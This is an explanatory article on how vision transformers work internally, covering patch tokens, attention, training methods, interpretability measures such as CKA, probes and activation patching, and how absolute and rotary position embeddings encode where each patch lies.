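# Internal mechanisms of vision transformers

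## What a vision transformer computes and how its insides are measured

A vision transformer (ViT) is a neural network that processes an image as a sequence of small square patches. It uses the transformer architecture behind modern language models and handles patches much as those models handle words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, Google Research, 2020) introduced the design. At the time, most image recognition used convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image and so build in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. A ViT has very little of this assumption built in. Any patch can exchange information with any other from the first layer on, and the network must learn during training which exchanges are useful, so it needs more training data. When trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.3 million labelled photographs,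 the early ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than comparable convolutional networks. After pretraining on 303 million labelled images, the largest one reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly higher than the best convolutional networks.

Nobody designed the vectors that a vision transformer computes between its input pixels and its output, so they aren't necessarily easy to interpret. Researchers try to determine what information these vectors hold, how it moves between them, and which parts of it affect the output.

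### From pixels to a class label

An image of height $H$ and width $W$ cut into square patches of side $P$ gives $N = HW/P^2$ patches. The model ViT-B/16, the "Base" size with patches 16 pixels on a side, cuts a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels into $14 \times 14 = 196$ patches, each containing $16 \times 16 \times 3 = 768$ colour values. The network flattens each patch's values into a list and multiplies the list by a learned matrix $\mathbf{E}$ to produce a vector of length $D$, called the patch token. ($D$ is also 768 in the Base model, but that is a coincidence; in the Large model it is 1,024.) The layers change the token's contents but not its position in the sequence.

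In front of the 196 patch tokens the network places one more learned vector, the class token, which papers write as [CLS] and which starts out the same for every image. To each of the 197 tokens it then adds a learned vector for that token's position:

$$\mathbf{z}_0 = [\mathbf{x}_{\text{class}};\ \mathbf{x}^1\mathbf{E};\ \dots;\ \mathbf{x}^{196}\mathbf{E}] + \mathbf{E}_{\text{pos}}$$

So $\mathbf{z}_0$ is a table of 197 rows and 768 columns. It passes through 12 blocks of the same form, each with its own weights. Block $\ell$ computes

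$$\mathbf{z}'_\ell = \text{MSA}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}_{\ell-1})) + \mathbf{z}_{\ell-1}$$

$$\mathbf{z}_\ell = \text{MLP}(\text{LN}(\mathbf{z}'_\ell)) + \mathbf{z}'_\ell$$

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and spread. MSA is multi-head self-attention. Within one attention head, learned matrices turn every normalised token into a query $\mathbf{q}$, a key $\mathbf{k}$ and a value $\mathbf{v}$, each of length $D_h = 64$ in ViT-B. The head then computes, for each token $i$,

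$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j / \sqrt{D_h})}{\sum_m \exp(\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_m / \sqrt{D_h})}, \qquad \mathbf{o}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}_j$$

The head compares the query of token $i$ with the key of every token, uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights, and returns the weighted average of the values. Twelve heads do this in parallel, and the block joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small two-layer network that expands each token from 768 to 3,072 numbers and back. The MLP and layer normalisation both process each token separately, so information moves between tokens only through attention.

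The denominator in the formula for $A_{ij}$ makes each token's attention weights sum to 1, so a token cannot attend to nothing. Even if no other patch holds anything useful for token $i$, the head can keep its output small only by putting the weight on tokens whose value vectors are short or cancel out. The formula does not fix the total weight a token receives. Evenly spread weights would each be 1/197, or about 0.005, but a single token can receive a total of up to 197 if every token puts its full weight on it.

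Both block equations end by adding the input back in, so a token's final state is its starting vector plus 24 additions, one from each attention layer and one from each MLP. This running sum is the residual stream. A layer can remove something from it only by adding the negative. Layer normalisation rescales the input to each layer but doesn't change the stream itself, so a token's vector can grow very long while the attention layers and MLPs still receive it at a standard scale.

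At the end, the network keeps only the class token, one row out of 197, normalises it, and passes it to a classifier. The patch tokens can influence the answer only through the information the class token has taken from them by attention. Some models average the patch tokens instead of using a class token. Dosovitskiy and colleagues first got very poor results with averaging, then traced the whole difference to the learning rate. With the right learning rate, both designs work about equally well.

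### Training methods and model sizes

The equations above say nothing about what the weights end up encoding. That depends on training, and the models in this literature come from a handful of methods. The original ViT learned by supervision: it predicted labels that people had assigned to images. DeiT-III is a later supervised recipe that does without Google's private image collection. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns from images and their captions. It trains an image network and a text network together, so that the vector of an image lies close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. (This is contrastive training; OpenCLIP is an open reproduction on public data.)

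DINO, introduced by Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021) in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trains without labels or captions by a method they call self-distillation. A student network and a teacher network of the same architecture receive different crops of one image, and the student learns to match the teacher's output. The teacher is a slow average of past students. After each step its weights become $\lambda\theta_t + (1-\lambda)\theta_s$, where $\theta_t$ and $\theta_s$ are the teacher's and student's weights and $\lambda$ rises from 0.996 to 1 over training. The output head sits on the class token, although DINO does not predict classes. The successors DINOv2 and DINOv3 keep this loss for the whole image and add one for single patches, in which the student predicts the teacher's vectors for patches hidden from the student. Predicting hidden patches from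 visible ones is called masked image modelling. MAE, the masked autoencoder, trains only on this task and predicts the raw pixels of the hidden patches.

The table gives the common sizes. The figures for Base, Large and Huge come from Dosovitskiy and colleagues, those for Small from Caron and colleagues, and those for the two largest from *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025).

| Model | Blocks | Token length | Heads | Parameters |
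|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | 12 | 384 | 6 | 21 million |
| ViT-Base | 12 | 768 | 12 | 86 million |
| ViT-Large | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 307 million |
| ViT-Huge | 32 | 1,280 | 16 | 632 million |
| ViT-giant (DINOv2) | 40 | 1,536 | 24 | 1.1 billion |
| ViT-7B (DINOv3) | 40 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.7 billion |

A supervised model, ViT-22B, is larger still. The number after the slash in a name such as ViT-B/16 is the patch side in pixels, which matters as much as model size when studying the internals. ViT-B/8 has the same number of parameters as ViT-B/16 but handles 785 tokens per image. The two largest models in the table also have four register tokens, which are extra learned vectors that the network discards at the output. Siméoni and colleagues trained the Small, Base and Large versions of DINOv3 to imitate the 7B model, so the internals of these smaller versions may be partly shaped by it.

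### Attention maps

The simplest way to examine a vision transformer's internals is to plot its attention weights. An attention map shows the weights that the class token assigns to the 196 patches in one head of one block, arranged on the 14 by 14 grid. ViT-B/16 produces 144 of these maps for each image, so researchers have to choose what to show. Caron and colleagues show single heads of the last block. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used attention rollout, which averages the weights over all heads and then multiplies the matrices of successive layers to account for the mixing of tokens across layers.

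An attention map records a head's attention weights exactly, but it is a poor guide to their effect. The head's output is $\sum_j A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$, so a patch with a large weight and a nearly zero value vector contributes almost nothing. After eleven blocks of mixing, a patch token can also hold information from anywhere in the image, so when the class token attends to it, a bright square on the map need not mean that the pixels under it mattered. Rollout accounts roughly for the mixing, but it ignores the value vectors and the MLPs, and its averaging over heads hides any differences in what the heads do.

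### Centered kernel alignment

To compare two layers, or two networks, one has to get around the fact that their neurons do not correspond. Layer 3 of one model may have 768 of them and layer 10 of another 1,024, in no common order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, compare arrangements of images instead. Run the same $n$ images through both networks and store the activations as matrices $X$ and $Y$ with one row per image. Then $K = XX^\top$ holds the similarity of every pair of images according to the first layer, and $L = YY^\top$ according to the second. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures how well these two tables agree:

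$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}, \qquad \text{HSIC}(K,L) = \frac{\text{tr}(KHLH)}{(n-1)^2}$$

Here $H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ subtracts the means, and HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion) is in effect a covariance between the two tables. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating a representation or scaling it uniformly leaves the score unchanged, but stretching it more in some directions than in others changes it. Kornblith and colleagues chose this property because, as they proved, any index unchanged by all invertible linear transformations gives the same answer for every full-rank representation with at least as many dimensions as there are images, which makes it useless for comparing them.

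The standard CKA estimator drifts towards 1 as features come to outnumber images, even when the two matrices are independent random noise. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) gives an approximation for the score in this case. For two random matrices of equal width $P$ and $n$ images, it is $P/(P+n+1)$. Flattening all 196 patch tokens of ViT-B into a single row gives 150,528 features per image, so pure noise would score about 0.99 with 1,024 images. With the tokens averaged down to 768 features and 10,000 images, it would score 0.07. A debiased estimator removes the effect and stays near zero for unrelated data. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) reports that adding noise or shuffling the correspondence between samples raised the biased score. *Do Vision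 Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021), the best-known use of CKA on vision transformers, approximates an unbiased estimator over batches of 1,024 images, so this objection does not apply to it.

Outliers are harder to correct for. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that if two sets of activations are identical except for one point, and that point moves far enough away, the CKA between them falls to the order of $1/n$. If the point moves in a direction that the next layer ignores, the network's output doesn't change. They also used optimisation to raise or lower the score while barely changing the network's behaviour. CKA weights directions by their variance, and a few extreme vectors can make it high or low. Raghu and colleagues themselves list CKA's reduction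 of everything to one number as a limitation.

### Linear probes

CKA measures how similar two layers are, but not what either contains. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the usual tool for that, the linear probe. A researcher freezes the network, records a token's vector $\mathbf{h}$ at some layer, and fits a linear function $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b$ that predicts a property of interest. On ViT-B, such a probe for a single quantity has 769 parameters. It is too simple to compute much by itself, so if it succeeds, the vector already contained the property in an easily readable form.

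A probe's score has to be judged against a baseline. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained probes on the patch tokens of a ViT-B/16, itself trained on image labels, to predict whether an object boundary runs through each patch. Average precision (the area under the precision-recall curve) rose from 0.456 before the first block to 0.833 after the fifth. Chance is about 0.34, the share of boundary patches in the test images. But the same probe reached about 0.60 on a network with random weights, so roughly half of the gain over chance does not depend on training. Small differences between layers also need careful interpretation. Sanghavi probed for depth, the distance of each patch from the camera, and reported that the best layer was 8, later than for boundaries, but the reported error is 0.0875 at both layer 5 and layer 8.

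A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Canonical Color as a Lens into Concept Decodability in Vision Encoders* (2026) studied mPLUG-Owl, a system that feeds the output of a vision transformer to a language model. Linear probes read object identity poorly from the vision transformer and better from later stages. Those stages receive the image only through the vision transformer, so it must have contained the information in a form that the linear probes missed. Reading too much into a successful probe is the opposite error and has a longer history. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews the shortcomings of probing in work on language models, where the method was already widely used.

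### Interventions

Attention maps, CKA and probes all observe a network that runs undisturbed. An intervention changes something inside and watches what happens. It can be as drastic as retraining: Raghu and colleagues trained new ViTs in which one block lacked its residual additions, and found that the layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it. More often the weights stay fixed and the experimenter alters the activations. Ablation deletes a component. Activation patching replaces one with its counterpart from another image:

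$$\mathbf{h}^{\,l}_{i}(\text{target}) \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{\,l}_{i}(\text{source})$$

The network then continues from layer $l$ as usual. If the output for the target image moves towards the output for the source image, the patched token $i$ carried information that the rest of the network uses.

Sanghavi removed from every patch token the direction $\mathbf{w}$ that the depth probe reads. The probe's error rose by 49 to 165%, while removing random directions had little effect. This result follows from arithmetic and doesn't show whether the model uses depth. Once the component along $\mathbf{w}$ is gone, $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h}$ is zero and the probe outputs the constant $b$ for every patch. A random direction in 768 dimensions is nearly at right angles to $\mathbf{w}$, so removing it barely changes the probe's output. Testing whether the model uses depth would require measuring how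 the removal changes its classifications. In a more informative experiment, Sanghavi swapped only the depth component between images and read it again with probes in later layers. After a swap in the middle layers, 76% of the change remained one layer later, but after an early swap, less than 5% remained two layers later. Later layers therefore partly recompute the signal, though whether the classifier depends on it remains open.

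### Readable and unused

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used a small example to show the difference between what a probe can decode and what a model uses. They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count one to ten black shapes on an empty background until it made no errors. The shapes are squares of one patch and rectangles of three, aligned with the patch grid so that each shape's tokens are known. For example, the model outputs 2 for an image containing shapes A and B, and 1 for a copy of the image without B.

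In the final layers, a linear probe on a token belonging to a shape predicts the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet patching shape A's token from the two-shape image into the one-shape image at those layers leaves the model's answer at 1, even though the two tokens hold different counts. This is partly due to the architecture, since the classifier uses only the class token, and nothing in a patch token can reach the class token after the last attention layer. In the layers just before that, the class token can still take in information from patch tokens, so the unchanged answer shows that it does not take in the count from this token in a way that affects the output.

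The pattern reverses in the middle layers, where the probe reads little from the shape tokens but patching A flips the answer from 1 to 2, even though A is present in both images and looks the same in each. By these layers, a probe reads the count from the class token with over 90% accuracy, but patching that token changes the answer only near the end of the network. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention is still writing information from the patch tokens into the class token in the middle layers, which revises whatever the experimenter puts there.

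The study is small, with one trained model, synthetic images and 20 image pairs. With three or four shapes, patching often failed to restore the full count. The study also shares a weakness with most patching experiments. By the final layers, the background tokens hold the count too, so swapping one shape's token leaves those copies in place. A null result of this kind shows that the model does not depend on that token, but it cannot by itself rule out that the model would use the same information from elsewhere.

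## How the model represents where each patch is

Without the position vectors $\mathbf{E}_{\text{pos}}$, a vision transformer would return the same class scores for a photograph and for a random shuffle of its patches. An attention score depends only on the vectors of the two tokens involved, and each head sums over all tokens in no particular order. If $Z$ is the table of tokens and $\Pi$ a matrix that reorders its rows, then

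$$\text{MSA}(\Pi Z) = \Pi\,\text{MSA}(Z)$$

Without position information, shuffling the inputs to a self-attention layer reorders its outputs in the same way without changing their values. The other layers process each token separately, so the same is true of the whole network. The class token therefore ends in the same state whatever the order of the patches. The network still receives the arrangement of pixels inside each patch, but it treats the image as an unordered collection of patches.

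### Absolute and rotary embeddings

The vectors in $\mathbf{E}_{\text{pos}}$ are learned absolute embeddings: one vector $\mathbf{p}_i$ for each place in the grid, which the network adds to the patch token $\mathbf{x}_i$ only once, before the first block. Shi, Birsak and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry without Position?*, expand the resulting attention score into four terms. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$ for the product of the query and key matrices, and leaving out the scaling factor, the score is

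$$(\mathbf{x}_i+\mathbf{p}_i)^\top M(\mathbf{x}_j+\mathbf{p}_j) = \mathbf{x}_i^\top M\mathbf{x}_j + \mathbf{x}_i^\top M\mathbf{p}_j + \mathbf{p}_i^\top M\mathbf{x}_j + \mathbf{p}_i^\top M\mathbf{p}_j$$

The first term compares the content of two patches, and the last compares only their positions, so a head can learn to favour, say, the patch directly to the left, whatever the image shows. After the first block, position is part of the token's vector, and later layers can use, move or overwrite it. Larger images have more patches than the model has position embeddings, so Dosovitskiy and colleagues interpolate between the learned embeddings.

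Rotary embeddings (RoPE) come from language models and add nothing to the tokens. Inside every attention layer, the network splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates it by an angle proportional to the token's coordinate. For a plane with frequency $\theta$ and two tokens at coordinates $m$ and $n$,

$$(R_{m\theta}\,\mathbf{q})^\top (R_{n\theta}\,\mathbf{k}) = \mathbf{q}^\top R_{(n-m)\theta}\,\mathbf{k}, \qquad R_\phi = \begin{pmatrix}\cos\phi & -\sin\phi\\ \sin\phi & \cos\phi\end{pmatrix}$$

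The two rotations combine into one, so the score depends on position only through the offset $n-m$. Planes that rotate quickly separate close neighbours, and those that rotate slowly separate distant patches. A ViT-B head has 64 dimensions, which form 32 planes. In the common version for images, 16 planes rotate according to the patch's row and 16 according to its column. *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer* (2024) proposes a variant with learned frequencies that mix both axes, because separate axes handle diagonal directions poorly. It reports large gains on images with higher resolution than the training images.

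The rotations do not change the value vectors, so position affects only the attention weights, but it does so in every block. DINOv3 uses rotary embeddings, while DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP use absolute ones. Some other models, such as BEiT, add a learned number to each attention score that depends on the offset between the two patches.

### What training makes of the learned embeddings

The absolute embeddings start training as a list of unrelated vectors, one per patch, numbered row by row, with no information about the grid. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that after training, nearby patches had similar embeddings, as did patches in the same row or column. This would explain why hand-designed two-dimensional embeddings brought no improvement. With a linear classifier fitted to five ImageNet images per class, ViT-B/16 scored 61.4% with no positional information, 64.2% with the plain list, and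 64.0% with either separate row and column embeddings or relative ones.

Networks trained without position embeddings can adapt to their absence, which may be why the loss is only three points for a network that cannot tell the top of an image from the bottom. *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024) reports an even smaller loss of 1.6% for a network trained this way, against 25.2% for swapping 25,000 pairs of pixels across the image. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) instead removed the embeddings from an already trained ViT-B, and its ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.2% to 24.9%. When they kept the embeddings but assigned them to the wrong patches, accuracy fell to 28.5%. Because attention doesn't depend on the order of its inputs, reordering the embeddings has exactly the same effect on the class token as reordering the patches,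 so 28.5% is also this model's accuracy on fully scrambled images. *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) concluded that ViTs are highly insensitive to patch order, which may be true for moderate shuffles but isn't true for this model when the patches are fully scrambled.

The training loss contains no term that rewards grid-like embeddings. Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022), in *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, proved for a simplified case that gradient descent finds spatial structure anyway. Their synthetic images consist of patches divided into groups of $C$ patches each. In every image one random group carries the label $y = \pm 1$: all its patches contain the vector $y\mathbf{w}^*$ plus noise. Most other patches contain only noise, but a few contain $+\mathbf{w}^*$ or $-\mathbf{w}^*$ at random, and these misleading patches outnumber the informative ones.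 Adding up all the patches therefore fails, and a classifier does better by checking whether a whole group agrees. The model is

$$F(X) = \sum_i \sigma\Big(N \sum_j S_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{x}_j\Big), \qquad S_{ij} = \frac{\exp(A_{ij}/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_r \exp(A_{ir}/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $N$ is the number of patches, $d$ the length of a patch vector, and $\sigma$ a polynomial. Training adjusts the vector $\mathbf{v}$ and the matrix $A$, which stands for the similarities between positional embeddings.

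Jelassi and colleagues proved that after gradient descent on polynomially many examples, with high probability, the $C$ largest entries in row $i$ of $A$ correspond exactly to the patches in the group of patch $i$, and the classification error tends to zero. In the proof, $\mathbf{v}$ first turns towards $\mathbf{w}^*$. The model then effectively sums over all patches, and the misleading ones keep its loss high. The entries of $A$ within groups now receive much larger updates than those between groups, attention begins to pool each group, and $\mathbf{v}$ can grow again. They also proved that a one-layer transformer can classify these images correctly with attention similarities that ignore the groups, so the group structure in $A$ comes from the training process and the task does not require it.

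The assumptions are strong. The model has one layer and one head, its attention weights are the same for every image, and training adjusts $A$ directly instead of the embeddings. Fixing the attention weights is a fairly mild assumption, since a small multi-layer ViT that computed attention from positions alone reached 68.9% on ImageNet, against 71.9% for the ordinary version. The assumptions about the data matter more. When the patches were Gaussian noise and the labels came from a small convolutional network, a one-layer ViT reached a low test error without recovering the structure. The theorem also yields groups of patches, not the row-and-column pattern of real embeddings.

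Position embeddings reflect which patches go together in the training data. In ordinary photographs these are neighbouring patches, but they don't have to be. Jelassi and colleagues cut small images into blocks, rearranged the blocks in the same way in every image, and trained a ViT on the result. The similarities between its position embeddings looked disordered until the researchers undid the rearrangement, which revealed local patterns.

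### Separating position from content

Neighbouring patches often look alike, since sky borders on sky and fur on fur. Their tokens would therefore be similar even in a network without positional information. To tell the two sources apart, Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, introduced a measure called the spatial similarity-distance correlation (SSDC):

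$$\text{SSDC} = \rho\big(\{S_{ij}\},\ \{-D_{ij}\}\big)$$

Here $S_{ij}$ is the cosine similarity of tokens $i$ and $j$, $D_{ij}$ is the number of grid steps between them, and $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation over all pairs. The score is near 1 if closer patches consistently have more similar tokens and near 0 if distance makes no difference. On natural images, an untrained ViT with no positional embeddings already scores about 0.6. Mannes therefore shuffled the patch contents before the first block but left the positional signals in place, so any structure that remained came from position.

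Mannes trained small ViTs on 100 ImageNet classes with different positional signals. The networks without embeddings developed spatial structure during training, but their SSDC fell to nearly zero in every layer under the shuffle. The networks with learned, sinusoidal (fixed wave-shaped) or rotary embeddings kept a substantial score. As a control, Mannes trained networks with learned embeddings but gave them the patches in a new random order at every step. Their scores also fell to nearly zero, so each positional vector must stand for the same place throughout training to have this effect.

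The networks also lost different amounts of accuracy on damaged images. The last two columns give each network's loss as a share of its normal accuracy.

| Positional signal in training | Accuracy | Lost to heavy JPEG compression | Lost to blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 64.6% | 29.8% |
| Learned, patches reshuffled at every step | 56.0% | 63.0% | 24.3% |
| Learned absolute | 64.1% | 43.5% | 18.4% |
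| Sinusoidal | 65.7% | 43.5% | 20.8% |
| Rotary | 69.0% | 29.9% | 14.7% |

Compression and blur damage a patch's contents but don't change its position, so a stable positional signal could plausibly help. But the comparison is confounded, because the networks that lose the most accuracy were also less accurate to begin with. In a more direct test, Mannes shrank the learned embeddings of trained networks to 40% of their size. The rise in SSDC across the first block, measured under the shuffle, fell from 0.47 to zero, and the share of accuracy lost to compression rose from 43% to 63%. However, the networks were not trained with embeddings this small, which could make them fragile for other reasons.

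### Row and column features in absolute-embedding models

Mannes and colleagues used the same shuffle to find out where this structure is found in large pretrained models. They studied four ViT-B models with absolute embeddings: DINO and three supervised models, which they call supervised ViT-B, AugReg and SAM (here a training method, not the segmentation model). For each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream entering the third block. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each token's vector as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Each dictionary had 3,840 features, with up to 64 active for any one token. For each of the 196 patch positions, they kept the feature most selective for its row and the one most selective for its column.

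Many places share the same features, so only 20 remained in supervised ViT-B and between 18 and 24 in the other models. In supervised ViT-B, 18 of the 20 each cover a band of one or two adjacent rows or columns, and the bands tile the grid in order. A feature is active on the same band whether the image shows cockatoos or a volcano.

Zeroing these features removes most of the position information that can be read from the stream. When the stream was passed through the autoencoder without other changes, a linear probe identified a patch's exact position 99.7% of the time, against 0.5% by chance. Zeroing the 20 features reduced this to 22.9%, while zeroing 20 random ones left it at 99.1%. SSDC fell to 0.23 or below in all four models, and later blocks did not restore it. In supervised ViT-B, zeroing only the row features lowered the $R^2$ of a probe for the row coordinate from 0.99 to 0.51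 and barely changed that of the column probe.

The fall to 22.9% overstates how much position information these 20 features hold, because an autoencoder never reproduces its input exactly. When Mannes and colleagues added back what the autoencoder had missed, probe accuracy recovered to 67% in supervised ViT-B and to between 57% and 93% across the four models, while SSDC stayed at 0.25 or below. This remainder evidently identifies places without arranging them like a grid. Probe accuracy alone cannot show whether a grid arrangement is present. When the researchers shuffled the original embeddings, a newly trained probe still identified every place perfectly, because each place still had its own vector.

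The strongest evidence that the classifier uses these features comes from swapping them while keeping the remainder in place. Giving each patch the positional features of the same patch in another image lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points. Giving it those of a different patch in the same image lowered accuracy by 24.8 points more than the first swap in supervised ViT-B, 24.2 more in AugReg and 31.4 more in SAM. DINO has no classifier to test. Both swaps insert features of normal strength, but only the second gives patches the wrong position. In one image, the second swap changed the prediction from coffee pot to water jug, with the pixels unchanged. Zeroing the features did less harm than scrambling them, so these classifiers perform worse with wrong positions than with none.

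Even supervised ViT-B keeps an accuracy of 56% with the scrambled features, about twice its accuracy when the embeddings are wrong from the start. The first two blocks have already used the correct positions by then, and the remainder still holds some position information, but the experiment does not separate these two explanations. Exact position also fades with depth in unedited models. Under the shuffle, the probe's accuracy at the entrance to the last block is 8% in supervised ViT-B but 69% in DINO, so training affects how deep position information persists. High-norm tokens lose more of it than other patches.

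### Position inside attention in rotary models

Autoencoders work badly on rotary models. In one such model, passing the stream through the autoencoder raised SSDC by up to 0.21 before any feature was zeroed, and no feature came close to the row and column selectivity found in absolute-embedding models. Mannes and colleagues instead edited the rotations themselves in DINOv3 ViT-B and three supervised models. They replaced $R_\phi$ with the identity matrix, which switches a rotation off exactly and can be limited to one axis, one range of blocks or one head.

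With the row rotations turned off in every block, the accuracy of a probe for a patch's row fell to about 8%, where chance is 7.1%, while the column probe stayed within 7 points of its normal accuracy. Turning off the column rotations instead made the column probe fail and left the row probe largely unaffected. The fall to chance follows from the symmetry of attention. With shuffled contents and no row signal, the patches in a column are interchangeable, so no probe could tell them apart. The more important result is that the column probe still worked, which shows that these networks can compute a patch's column without using rows.

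Rotations encode only the offsets between patches, yet probes can recover absolute rows and columns. At the input to the fifth block, the probes were 95 to 100% accurate for patches at the edge of the image but only 14 to 56% accurate for those at the centre. The image border may provide absolute position, because a patch in the top row has no neighbours above it and so attends over a different set of offsets. The class and register tokens are another possible source. The network does not rotate them, so they behave like tokens at coordinate zero, and a patch's offset from them is its absolute position. When Mannes and colleagues blocked the patches from attending to these tokens, accuracy at the edge was still 72 to 91%. That remaining information must come from the border, since nothing else then distinguishes one place from another. The extra tokens still matter, above all in DINOv3, where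 blocking attention to them cut SSDC at this depth from 0.95 to 0.19.

A rotary model applies its rotations in every block, so it can recover position information after losing it. Mannes and colleagues switched off all rotations in the first six blocks and kept them in the rest. By the last block, 50 to 71% of the normal SSDC had returned, counting the level with no rotations at all as zero. Models differ in whether early or late rotations preserve more spatial structure. One supervised ViT-B keeps more with rotations only in its last six blocks than with rotations only in its first six (71% against 48%), while DINOv3 keeps more with rotations only in its first six (85% against 50%).

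Some attention heads contribute more to this recovery than others, and most of those heads restore mainly one axis. In each of the three supervised models, removing the head that restored the most SSDC also lowered accuracy the most during recovery, by 4.3 to 7.6 points. This result is limited because a "head" here means the same head number in six successive blocks, which share no weights. The head also matters mainly in a damaged network, since removing it with the early rotations intact lowers accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.2 points.

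Mannes and colleagues also tested a model trained with both absolute and rotary embeddings. The absolute embeddings supply most of the spatial structure in the early blocks, and the rotations supply most of it in the late blocks. Turning off the rotations cut ImageNet accuracy from 80.5% to 37.4%, even though a probe at the input to the fifth block could then read exact position slightly better than before (88.6% against 85.1%).

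### Two views of the same scene

Position information in a patch's embedding is a problem when the same object appears at different places in two images, because its embeddings may then differ. To study this in 14 pretrained models, Shi and colleagues cut two overlapping crops from the same photograph, offset by one to three patches, and compared the tokens of the shared region, where the pixels are identical. At an offset of three, the average cosine similarity was 0.53 in DINOv2, 0.66 in DINOv3 and 0.74 in the original ViT. They then renumbered the patches so that each part of the scene had the same position in both crops. Similarity rose to 0.96 in DINOv3 and 0.93 in the original ViT, but only to 0.58 in DINOv2. It fell from 0.69 to 0.62 in SigLIP2, a model trained on images and captions.

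Shi and colleagues attribute all of the original mismatch to position because the pixels shared by the two crops are identical. But each crop also contains a strip that the other lacks, and attention mixes information from that strip into the shared tokens. The renumbering removes most of the mismatch in some models, which shows that position accounts for most of it there, but in DINOv2 most of the mismatch remains.

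Shi and colleagues also matched patches between the left and right images of 370 stereo pairs. With DINOv2, the average error was 12.6 pixels normally, 38.1 without position embeddings, and 65.3 when the embeddings were shuffled differently in each image. When both images had the same shuffled order, the error was 9.9 pixels. They conclude that, for absolute embeddings, consistency between views matters more than correct positions. The test is biased toward this conclusion because most objects in these pairs shift by less than one patch, so matching each token to the one with the same position embedding, regardless of content, would be nearly right. The result shows how strongly position marks the tokens, but it is weaker evidence about whether the tokens capture the geometry of the scene.

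VGGT, a model that combines several views of a scene, takes its tokens from a DINOv2-type network with the usual absolute position embeddings and passes them through 24 further layers. When Shi and colleagues ran their overlapping crops through it, the similarity of matching tokens fell until between the sixth and tenth of these layers, then rose to nearly 1 by the last. Probes could still recover each token's row and column almost perfectly in the later layers, so VGGT makes matching tokens similar without discarding their positions.

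## How far attention reaches in each layer

Any patch can attend to any other from the first layer on, so how far a head reaches after training has to be measured.

### Mean attention distance

Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced the usual measure, the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. For one head and $N$ patches,

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\tilde A_{ij}\,\lVert \mathbf{c}_i-\mathbf{c}_j\rVert, \qquad \tilde A_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}A_{ik}}$$

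where $\mathbf{c}_i$ is the centre of patch $i$ in pixels. Researchers then average $d$ over many images. The class token has no place in the image, so this version leaves it out and rescales the remaining weights to sum to 1. It follows Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, who also divide by the diagonal of the grid to get a score between 0 and 1.

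On the 14 by 14 grid of ViT-B/16, an interior patch that splits its weight equally among itself and its four direct neighbours has an average attention distance of $(0 + 4 \times 16)/5 = 12.8$ pixels. For a patch that spreads its weight evenly over all 196 patches, the distance is about 86 pixels at the centre of the image and 161 in a corner. The average over the whole grid is 116.5 pixels, so even a head with uniform attention has an average distance of only about half the width of the image.

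### Local and global heads

Dosovitskiy and colleagues computed this distance for every head of a large ViT on 128 images. In the lowest layers, some heads attended to most of the image, while others stayed at or near the query patch. Distances grew with depth, and in the second half of the network most heads attended widely. Raghu and colleagues repeated the measurement on 5,000 images with ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14. They also found a mixture of local and global heads in the two lowest layers, and found only global heads in the two highest.

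The local heads may serve the same function as early convolutional layers. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested hybrids, in which a ResNet (a standard convolutional network) processes the image before the transformer does, and found that highly local attention was less pronounced in them. Raghu and colleagues took subsets of the heads in the first block, from the most local to the most global, and used CKA to measure how similar their outputs were to those of early ResNet layers. Similarity fell steadily as the mean attention distance grew. They call this an interventional test, but they compared parts of an unaltered network. The comparison shows that local heads compute more ResNet-like features, but not whether classification depends on them.

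### What the average hides

Like an attention map, attention distance ignores the value vectors, so a head can get a high score while moving almost nothing.

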